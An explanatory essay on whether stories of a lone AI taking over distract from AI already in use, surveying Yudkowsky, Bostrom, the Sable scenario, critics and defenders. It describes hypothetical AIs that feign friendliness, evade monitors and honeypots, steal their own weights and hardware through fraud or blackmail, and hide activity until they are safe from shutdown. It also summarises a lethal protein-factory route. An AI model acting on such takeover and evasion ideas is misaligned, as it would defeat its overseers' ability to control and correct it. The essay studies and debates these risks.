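# Do stories of a lone AI taking over draw attention away from AI already in use?

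## The story of an AI that starts with nothing, and the AI in use today

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more AIs gain power that humans can no longer reverse. Writers on AI risk have described such events for decades. In one especially well-known kind of scenario, the lone-seed story, a single AI begins with almost no money, hardware or allies and ends up with enough power to overcome humanity. Critics make the distraction charge, arguing that the story draws attention to machines nobody has built and away from deployed AI, meaning AI in use by the public, by organisations or inside the company that made it. Defenders reply that the story describes only the minimum danger a very capable AI would pose, since an AI that started with money and access would find takeover easier.

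Whether the charge is fair depends partly on what the stories contain, and they have changed a good deal.

### Self-improvement and the seed AI

The idea behind the story comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. His argument does not require the machine to be alone or without resources, and would apply equally to one that belonged to a government.

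The lone machine came later, with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The entry *seed ai* on the discussion site LessWrong credits him with the term. A seed AI starts with modest abilities and becomes far more capable by improving its own design. In LessWrong's version, it does this by repeatedly rewriting its own code without human help. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) takes as its default scenario a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then develops technologies such as nanotechnology, the building of objects atom by atom, as fast as physics allows. That AI would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

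In 2001, Yudkowsky regarded this seed AI scenario as the cautious assumption for anyone designing a safe AI, but he also thought it the most likely course of events. Even in this text, the earliest of those discussed here, he allowed for a world with many AIs. He listed a single AI among the comfortable assumptions and a population of AIs with different goals among the cautious ones, because one hostile AI "possibly among millions" could do severe damage.

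Yudkowsky (2007), in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), explained why one machine might pull far ahead by analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to self-improvement. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, and then progress stops. If each triggers 1.0006, the total has no limit. Fermi's team added material slowly and steadily, yet the reactor's behaviour changed abruptly at the threshold, and Yudkowsky thought an AI might make a similar jump after years of dull progress.

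He also concluded that if crossing the threshold matters that much, the future may depend mainly on whichever mind crosses it first, and that a sufficiently powerful mind might need little time to build its own infrastructure. The story of a lone AI that starts with nothing relies mostly on these two claims. The first explains why there is only one AI to worry about, and the second explains why its starting resources hardly matter. Someone who rejects either claim has much less reason to begin the story with a machine that owns nothing.

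### Bostrom's sequence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the story its best-known academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom said would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. The list also gives a fair idea of what the AI lacks at the start, since it would need hacking to steal hardware and money, and manipulation to win supporters.

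The takeover then runs through four phases. In the first, researchers build a seed AI, which becomes steadily more useful in improving itself. In the second, the AI does most of that work, and an intelligence explosion follows. In the third, it prepares in secret, forming a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping from human control. In the fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing humans at once to remove opposition.

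Bostrom's AI starts with some resources. A reader's notes on the chapter, posted as *Superintelligence* (2020), describe an AI that at first relies on its human programmers. It has a laboratory and a staff, but it gains standing in the outside world only after it becomes superintelligent.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading-group guide, doubted that greater intelligence would bring greater power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse, with a much larger brain but no corresponding power. A participant in the group's discussion worried instead about an AI with one narrow skill, such as trading or war planning, that worked inside a hedge fund or a national military. People might be unable to stop such a system before it was too late because it operated within accepted institutions. This worry is close to the critics' view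 of where the danger lies.

The AI's escape in the lone-seed story raises the question of containment, which means keeping an AI cut off from the outside world, or from the means to copy itself or gain resources. Yudkowsky, one of the main authors of such stories, told designers in 2001 to assume that they could not forcibly constrain an AI, and to work on its goals instead. If the stories have pushed research towards containment, that effect runs against his advice.

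### What Sable has at the start

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a new version of the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It follows Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic has just finished training. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic sets Sable to work overnight on hard mathematical problems, running it on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models, rather than on a spare computer. Sable has long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces the book's estimate that a human would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable does in the sixteen-hour run.

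Sable also starts under guard, with no direct internet access. Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website, in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, that they gave the company AI supervisors and honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) so that readers would not attribute Sable's success to cynicism about AI companies. The safeguards fail because Sable's way of thinking changes during the night into a form the monitors cannot recognise. It then solves the problems in a way that leads Galvanic's next round of training to build Sable's plan into later copies.

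The next part of the story matters most for the distraction charge. Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, who run it on their own networks. Only after this release do the copies coordinate, steal the file that contains the model and obtain 2,000 GPUs through theft, fraud, blackmail or diverted computing capacity. That is one hundredth of the hardware Sable had on its first night. The isolated AI with few resources, familiar from older stories, appears in the middle of this plot, while paying customers are running other copies of it.

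From there Sable depends heavily on people using it. It tampers with a smaller model, Sable-mini, which Galvanic then releases to the public. Copies earn money as remote freelancers, befriend lonely people, run scams and influence lobbyists. Containment does work at some military AI laboratories, which Sable cannot reach because their networks have no outside connection. Sable later engineers a pandemic, and governments and companies give every available GPU to Sable-mini because it can design treatments. Deaths among workers end the remaining resistance to automation.

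Recursive self-improvement comes last. Sable tries it early but gives up, because it cannot redesign itself without risking a change to its own goals. It succeeds and becomes superintelligent only three years after leaving the laboratory, when it already runs much of what remains of the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares largely reverse Bostrom's order, in which the intelligence explosion came first and worldly power followed.

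The 2025 story begins inside a well-equipped company and continues through an ordinary commercial release. A critic who attacks it as a tale about an AI with no resources is attacking an older text. But the critic has a good answer in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the plot could have jumped from the first night to superintelligence. In their view, the months of commercial use help the reader follow the story, but the outcome does not depend on them.

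*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* warns against giving AIs "the power to affect the world", but says the time to act is before Sable escapes, when Galvanic sees warning signs and carries on, and that after the escape it is too late. Someone persuaded by this would want to stop companies from building such systems, and might well see rules about how a bank or a hospital uses its AI as a minor matter.

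### AI in late 2026

An agent is an AI that uses tools such as a browser, email or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported that month in "OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...". Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects. This gives a Dot access to its user's money, whereas Sable's copies had to steal, cheat or find work to get money.

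A Dot with that kind of permission is a small example of an integrated system, meaning a deployed AI that people have given standing access to accounts, money, code, infrastructure or weapons. A larger example is Anthropic's use of its own model, Claude, which wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in October in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...". Anthropic also estimated in a September post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

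Good would have recognised this, since machines now do a growing share of the work of designing machines. But Claude is not a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense, because it works under human supervision, on hardware that a company pays for, and people decide whether to use the results. The figures also do not show which side of Yudkowsky's threshold the process is on, since the machines' share of the work could rise whether improvements feed on one another or gradually run out.

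Containment is a poor fit for AI systems that are integrated with other services. A personal agent cut off from email and shops would be safe but useless, because it needs that access to do its job. The people responsible for an integrated system have to decide which permissions it gets, which actions need a person's approval, how quickly someone can withdraw its access and who pays for the damage when it goes wrong. Takeover is still possible. An AI that starts with broad permissions could abuse them, and so could the people in charge of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. A supervisor watching only for an escape could miss both dangers, since neither requires the AI to escape.

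### What "divert" has to mean

Stories of AI takeover divert attention from deployed AI only if it gets less attention than it would have if the stories had never circulated. This is a claim about crowding out, in which a rise in attention or money for one concern causes a fall for another. Supporting it requires a comparison. It is easy to show that people talk about AI takeover and that integrated systems get less scrutiny than they deserve, but neither fact establishes that the stories caused the lack of scrutiny.

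A falling share of papers on deployed AI can mislead, because their number may still be growing. If researchers publish 100 papers on deployed AI and 10 on takeover in one year, and 300 and 90 a few years later, the share on deployed AI drops from 91% to 77% even though the number of those papers triples. Without the takeover stories, there might have been 350 papers on deployed AI in the later year, in which case the stories did some harm. Or there might have been only 200, because alarm about takeover brought money and people into the whole field. The published totals are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

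The charge also concerns a specific story, in which a lone AI starts with nothing and takes over. Fear that AI will cause human extinction through systems that companies and armies already run directs attention towards AI in use. Evidence about "existential risk" in general (the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) therefore bears only indirectly on the story of the lone AI.

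Attention could shift in public concern, research effort, or rules and budgets, and each requires a different comparison. Public concern is the easiest to test, because researchers can randomly assign people to read about an AI catastrophe or something else, then ask both groups how much they worry about present harms such as biased decisions and fraud. But a few minutes of reading may do little to people who have already seen decades of films on the theme.

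Nobody can assign whole research fields at random, so the comparison has to rely on growth over time, what researchers worked on before they turned to takeover, and what their funders would otherwise have supported. The result also depends heavily on how studies are classified. A study of whether an email agent obeys an order to stop could count as work on takeover or as work on a product already on sale.

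Crowding out is most plausible in rules and budgets, because a legislature has limited time and a regulator has a fixed number of staff. It is also hardest there to establish what would have happened without the stories. A law written with a runaway AI in mind may have taken the place of a law on hiring software, or it may have passed in a year when no law on hiring software could have passed. To tell which, researchers would need to look beyond the law's text to the bills that failed, the priorities of the lawmakers who wrote them, and the record of similar governments where the stories had less influence.

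## The case that the story misdirects research and policy

People mostly make the distraction charge in opinion pieces and interviews, and they leave part of the reasoning unstated. The full argument has five steps.

1. The story of a lone AI that breaks out and conquers the world is vivid, so people remember it and repeat it.
2. In the story, the danger lies in the model itself and in its escape.
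3. People who accept that picture look for safety in containment, and in tests that a model must pass before its release.
4. Attention, money and officials' time are limited.
5. So the AI systems that already hold power in companies, armies and public services go ungoverned.

Anyone can check where the stories place the danger by reading them, and the description fits Bostrom's book better than the story of Sable, whose plot depends on a commercial release. Nearly all the other claims in the list are empirical. We would need evidence about readers to show that a vivid story changes what they worry about or steers them towards containment. Nobody disputes that resources are limited, but the last step also needs evidence of crowding out.

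Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars of AI and related fields in the summer of 2020. One said that the thought experiments in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark made superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but that this did not make it the greatest risk. The interviewees disagreed about how likely superintelligence was but agreed that it drew attention away from other things, including AI's benefits. One complained that nobody tells stories about the useful work AI does in factories, farms and postal sorting.

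Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that these are experts' opinions about what the public hears. Some relied on a view of the technology that is now outdated, such as one scientist's belief that human-level AI belonged to science fiction.

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that catastrophe "sells too well" and that problems such as misinformation and lost privacy look trivial next to human annihilation. Experiments can test whether people compare risks this way.

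### Critics with different targets

The best-known version of this argument is *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in the science journal Nature. The editors argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute in New York, told the journal that open letters from industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

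Neither complaint depends on the machine being alone or starting with nothing. The editors also worried about a catastrophe, but they wanted people to discuss a different one. They thought the race to build AI-powered weapons was making a disastrous war more likely.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) develops the military side of this argument. Armed forces have long had engineering standards for safety, including a US standard that aims to eliminate hazards wherever possible. The paper argues that with AI, armed forces have let technologists decide how much risk is tolerable, and so have handed life-or-death decisions to people whom no legislature supervises. If that is right, it is a serious failure to govern integrated systems. But the paper attributes this failure to the push to adopt AI for military use, which would exist without any story about an AI escaping.

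Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the most prominent critics, focuses more on motives. According to the summary of her 2023 remarks in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she regards talk of an existential threat as a diversion tactic by people who are themselves investing heavily in AI companies, and she doubts the credibility of those who praised the technology and then began warning about it. Proving bad motives would not show that the warnings crowd out other concerns, though, and even sincere warnings may do so.

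The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna rely more on the claim that the threat is imaginary. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, August 2023), they listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing as the real dangers, and called for regulation based on research into them. Bender has not softened her view. *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (UW Tech Policy Lab, 2026) quotes her remark that by "AI" companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". This version of the argument is the most vulnerable to advances in AI. Wrongful arrests matter regardless, but the larger danger becomes harder to dismiss as a sales pitch as AI becomes more capable.

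In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan asked whether the danger of extinction from AI was as pressing as a pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change. They did not need to call the danger imaginary to question its urgency. They argued that if the industry leaders who had just signed a statement about extinction believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments.

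Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech objects to the concept of AGI, usually understood as a machine that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In the subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy, he calls it "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". His objection applies to optimists as well, because a company that promises AGI will cure disease relies on the same idea as a writer who warns that it will kill us. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* also treats AGI as a distraction, arguing that the ambition to build it draws attention away from better-defined goals. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* comes closer to the story of a lone AI taking over, since it singles out Yudkowsky's fear of a runaway superintelligence. It holds that such ideas would have stayed on the fringe if powerful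 executives and officials had not taken them up.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on where defences belong

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor have worked out the most detailed alternative. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, they argued against the assumption that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. Their main example is phishing, in which fraudsters send emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The useful defences operate later, in the filters that scan incoming mail and the lists of known malicious addresses.

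They were writing mainly about misuse, and said the argument applied less strongly to other failures. This limit matters for the Sable story because nobody asks Sable to take over, so the takeover isn't misuse. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, extended the argument to AIs that act against their users' intentions. They wrote that a system has to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible robbed the shop, for example, it would not be put in charge of a factory.

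Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from a misaligned AI "speculative", by which they mean that the risk may turn out to be zero once more is known. They use the word for the kind of uncertainty astronomers had in early 2025, when they gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more observation would show which.

Their argument is weakest in its confidence that organisations will give AI systems more power only gradually, as the systems earn it. They wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, but by late 2026 companies were letting agents spend customers' money and write most of their code. A system might also behave well until it had enough power, which they regard as an engineering problem that testers can work on before and during use. However, fast adoption makes their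 own recommendation more urgent, because safeguards around permissions matter more when organisations grant those permissions before a system has earned them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts much of this and objects only to the blanket rule, since some measures work best on the model and others on the product built around it.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also make a version of the charge that does not depend on limited attention. They argue that protecting against a runaway superintelligence can make ordinary risks worse. Keeping powerful models in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates economic and political power, which is one of the ordinary risks. Spreading models widely reduces that concentration but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. A legislature with unlimited time and money would still face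 this conflict, and would do damage if it legislated for the wrong future.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, blames decades of accumulating vetoes and procedure in the US government, rather than takeover stories, for how little governments have done to make society more resilient. It argues that restrictions on AI companies are tempting because a president can impose them alone, whereas resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. It adds that Washington had taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. This counts against the claim that takeover stories crowd out attention to deployed AI, since a government that can't act on measures both camps support would probably have neglected deployed AI anyway.

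Helen Toner of Georgetown University has a different objection to testing before release. In remarks that the advocacy group Encode reproduced in 2026, she said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally, and that barriers to release would only prolong the time when nobody outside the company has access to the models. Sable's plan also begins inside Galvanic, before the release.

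### The risk from one more biologist

The physician John Sotos made a starker argument before most of this debate began. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he distinguished a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts on the world, such as weapons, laboratories and even words. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent. He killed on a huge scale because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and he could not have done so in Switzerland.

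The dangerous peripheral systems already exist, and so do people willing to misuse them. These people can also use what Sotos calls savants, programs that far exceed human ability in only one or a few fields. He concluded that money should go first to protecting the peripheral systems and limiting the danger from savants, above all in biotechnology. He considered worry about superintelligence secondary and possibly unnecessary.

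He supported this with a calculation. Suppose *N* people could each end civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year. The median time civilisation survives is then ln(0.5) / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*)). With 3,000 molecular biologists and a one-in-a-million chance for each, that is 231 years. One more biologist shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and one more shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos suggested that the first superintelligence might matter no more than that extra biologist.

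The result depends on the machine being about as dangerous as a biologist. Sotos also considered a far more dangerous one, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and treated it as equivalent to 50,000 extra people. If that machine joins the original 3,000 biologists, his formula cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. He argued that 50,000 people with the skill to end civilisation are a nearer and more likely prospect than software that wants to kill everyone. That may be so, but it is a forecast, and the formula provides no evidence for it.

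### Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction

Swoboda and colleagues turned the charge into a formal argument so that they could examine its parts. Their first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public debate on AI policy, while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
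- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that may exist later.

Their second premise is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from real harms today. The conclusion follows, so any fault must lie in the premises.

Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear more simply. Executives are prominent, but many academics and politicians also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. On framing, they argue that companies respond to present harms that damage their brands, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically false pictures. Whistleblowers had also accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop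 staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests that the company would rather hear less about any kind of danger. In response to the claim about politicians, they point to recent measures on deepfakes and other present harms.

On the second premise, they argue that attention need not be zero-sum, and they cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. They concede that there could be some distraction. For instance, someone worried about bias might put money into cleaning up training data, and someone worried about extinction might think that money wasted. Overall, they judge the charge "largely unsupported".

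That fairly describes the evidence they examined, but it proves less than it seems to. Interest in AI ethics could have grown and still be lower than it would have been without stories of AI takeover. ChatGPT is a plausible cause of the investment boom, but they do not test that explanation against the alternative. One of the group, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. This doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is a reason to notice where the burden of proof falls. The reconstruction also requires all four effects at once, although a critic's case would hold if only one of them displaced work on present harms.

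More importantly, all four effects concern who talks about AI and what they talk about. None of them involves people believing that the danger lies in a model's escape and choosing containment as a result. Someone could accept every objection in the paper and still think the story misleads engineers and regulators about where to put safeguards.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price replied to the Nature editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title sums up a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

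Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. The evening before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could damage the seals in its booster rockets. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk at about one in 100. Price proposes a stricter standard for a technology that might kill everyone. He borrows a rough figure from commercial aviation of about one serious accident in ten million flights.

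On this view, the two sides have different burdens of proof, and those who want to set the danger aside must show that it is extraordinarily unlikely. Price argues that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to show this, and he thought it "little short of reckless" for them to dismiss leading scientists' warnings as fearmongering. He considers the objection that his rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. He agrees that this would be a problem if the claimed probabilities were tiny, but he says that those claimed for AI are not.

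Price has a good answer to the view, expressed in Nature's headline, that people should stop talking about catastrophe. But his rule is for deciding which risks to take seriously, and the misdirection charge is largely about how to respond to those risks. Narayanan and Kapoor could take the risk of an AI takeover seriously and still want the safeguards placed around AI already in use. Price's rule also lowers the threshold for taking seriously the Nature editors' own fear of a war with AI weapons.

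Price asks why people should not care about both immediate and long-term risks. He accepts that money and time are finite, and recommends a joined-up approach to avoid wasteful specialisation. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article in TIME, likewise argued that work on present problems could help to prevent extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* (2025) is closer to the critics' position. It recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks, while making sure they understand existential risks.

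### Do the stories recommend containment?

Moving from stories of escape to a focus on containment looks odd, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom told such stories largely to show that containment would fail. Yudkowsky's advice of 2001 shows that he did not trust it. Sotos reports that Bostrom expected a superintelligence to foresee and evade every defence people devised, since it might be as far above us as we are above beetles. Both men concluded that a machine's goals had to be right before it became powerful. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing that nobody should build such a machine at all.

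Some prominent readers have not accepted the moral of these stories, and Swoboda and colleagues collected several examples. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers, though by 2023 he was worried about existential risk from malicious use. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, which would give humanity many chances to intervene before the economy could run without people. Swoboda and colleagues reply that anything worth calling a superintelligence could use trade, persuasion and manipulation to get past most of these checkpoints.

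Sotos most explicitly took the opposite lesson from Bostrom. A superintelligence with no way to communicate or act "carries no threat", he wrote, and even a brilliant plan takes time if it requires seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox. People could use that time, so it makes sense to limit the tools the machine can reach.

The plots allow this reading. An escape story needs a gap in the defences, and a reader who sees the AI slip through will naturally think of closing it. Some defences even hold, as at the military laboratories that Sable never reaches. Containment is also practical because its methods, such as cutting network links and restricting the tools and accounts an AI can use, are available now, whereas nobody can yet guarantee an AI's goals.

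So readers can take the opposite lesson, and a few have, but their use of it gives the charge little support. Schmidt and Pinker used it to play down the danger, which is unlikely to attract money for containment. Sotos used it to argue for protecting existing weapons, laboratories and infrastructure, much as the critics recommend. The present-day dispute over control is also the reverse of what the charge suggests, because the critics of takeover stories trust external controls and the people who expect superintelligence do not. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control without alignment is enough.

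Interest in containment does not always draw attention away from AI already in use. In 2026 the legal research group LawAI helped organise an event on recent containment failures by AI agents, and one of its directors said the issues had gone from theoretical to urgent within weeks.

The charge is stronger if critics direct it at all work done on the model before release, instead of at containment alone. Giving an AI the right goals and testing it are also laboratory work, and neither settles which decisions a hospital or an army should hand over. *The Factory-Gate Fallacy*, a 2026 essay that criticises AI safety from inside the field, describes the mistake as believing that safety "is finished where the thing is made". People who believe this think the danger is the frontier model, which a handful of companies build, so the experts should mostly work at those companies. A reader could reach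 that conclusion as easily from the lesson Yudkowsky and Bostrom intended as from the one they rejected.

The belief that safety is a property of models may have another source, however. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2024 post that it persists because it would be so convenient if it were true. A company could test a model, declare it safe and release it, and would be liable only if the model itself failed.

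## The reply that the story only sets a lower bound

Without addressing where safeguards belong, defenders of the lone-seed story reply that it shows only the minimum danger, because an AI that starts with nothing would find it hardest to win. Someone who tells the story is therefore not denying that AI in companies and armies is dangerous, and may think it even more dangerous than a lone AI.

Yudkowsky used the phrase "lower-bound model" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In his model, the AI gets onto the internet and emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a microscopic factory that builds better machinery. That machinery makes artificial bacteria, which spread through the atmosphere into people's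 blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

"Lower bound" here refers mainly to the method. Yudkowsky meant that a sufficiently powerful AI could do at least as well as the plan involving proteins in a beaker, and might well find something better. He was not predicting that it would use that plan. This makes the plan hard to argue with, because blocking it would do little to rule out a takeover. A law requiring DNA companies to screen their orders would obstruct this route, and Sotos, who wanted money spent on protecting biotechnology, would presumably have approved, but Yudkowsky would expect the AI to find another route.

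He made the claim about resources separately, writing that a powerful enough AI needs only "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence" to become independent of human infrastructure. An email account would probably be enough. He also said that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, and that he heard this less often after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. That is a fair point against those critics, but predicting a protein's shape is a much smaller task than designing a working factory out of proteins.

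### The hidden premise

The defenders reply with an a fortiori argument, reasoning that what holds in a harder case holds all the more in an easier one.

1. An AI of some high level of ability could take over the world with little more than an internet connection.
2. An integrated system has more access than that.
3. More access never makes an AI of the same ability less dangerous.
4. So an integrated system of that ability could take over too.

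Yudkowsky does not state the third premise, but one of his lists shows why it is attractive. The list gives examples of AIs so dangerous that their makers would have to get the AIs' goals right on the first try. One is smart enough to build a nanosystem and has explicit permission to build it. Another has no permission, so it must also be smart enough to break out onto the internet and pay someone to put the ingredients together. An AI with permission can therefore be dangerous with less ability.

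The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrow. It covers only AIs with the ability named in the first premise, which a bank's customer-service agent presumably lacks. It also shows only that the integrated system is at least as dangerous as the isolated one. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could win with an email account, so in his view a fleet of drones would hardly improve its chances. But an army deciding whether to give an AI control of its drones needs to know about weaker systems, which might be able to win only with the drones.

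### Whether more access is always worse

Access often comes with supervision. When a bank lets an AI make payments, it can log every transfer, set spending limits and have staff check for anything odd. A copy running on stolen hardware faces none of this. The bank's AI might even do less harm paying bills under audit than it did when it only advised staff who trusted it.

A defender can keep the premise by adding "other things being equal", since the auditor, not the power to pay, makes the AI safer. But organisations decide on access and supervision together, so other things are seldom equal. A bank can't use an argument that holds supervision fixed to judge whether its own arrangement is safe.

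In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky expected people to build AI into the whole economy. He thought the situation would be "in many ways even more dangerous" if they held back instead.

Karnofsky's reason is that the world would still be full of computers. If people kept human-level AI to a tiny share of them, the world would be, in a phrase he borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that found enough security holes could copy itself onto other computers with little competition for the space. It could recruit a few human helpers and earn money until those helpers were renting servers for a huge number of copies. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people running financial trading strategies.

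This compares two worlds, whereas the hidden premise is about one AI with more or less access. The AI in the cautious world has less access, but it benefits because nobody else's AI is using the computers. Still, governments choose policies for a whole country or the whole world. A policy that slowed the spread of AI would give each system less access and fewer rivals, and we can't work out the net effect from the a fortiori argument.

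It is uncertain how much protection rival AIs would give. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power would not help if AIs shared goals that conflict with ours and were willing to coordinate, because the outcome would then depend on their combined numbers and resources. He assumes they coordinate and asks only whether they would win. Someone who expects AIs from competing companies to expose one another can reject that assumption and still accept his answer.

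### What defenders have written about integration

Karnofsky's main scenario doesn't require the AI to be superintelligent or to start with few resources, though some critics give the impression that people who fear takeover have thought only about escape. He took rough figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing a human-level AI might need. If training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, the computers that did the training could then run about 300 million copies for a year.

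He estimates that several hundred million copies would be over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do anything a person can do at a computer, and the copies could earn money to pay for more copies.

The inputs are guesses, chosen for a world in which such an AI arrives around 2036, and Karnofsky says that treating it as one model from one training run is a simplification. The result depends on the ratio between the inputs. If the first human-level AI takes far more computing power to train than to run, its developer will have the hardware to run an enormous workforce of copies when training ends, though it could choose to leave most of its computers idle.

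He then describes how people would give these AIs power because it was profitable. The AIs help to make high-level decisions in companies, and perhaps operate cars, robots, military drones and aircraft. They mostly behave well while their numbers grow, because people could still stop an early revolt by shutting down or attacking the few places that house most of the servers. Before they act, they need property that is safe from shutdown. They might get it through human allies, or by faking their activity on a company's own machines so that they appear to be working for it. A few get caught misbehaving along the way, but people keep using AI.

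In a later interview, Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra describes the far end of this process as "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems integrated with mines, factories, chip plants and the robots to run them. If a plague killed every human, such systems could repair themselves, keep their power stations going and expand. Blake Richards and his co-authors object that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips. They are right for as long as people do that work, but in Cotra's account integration eventually makes those people unnecessary.

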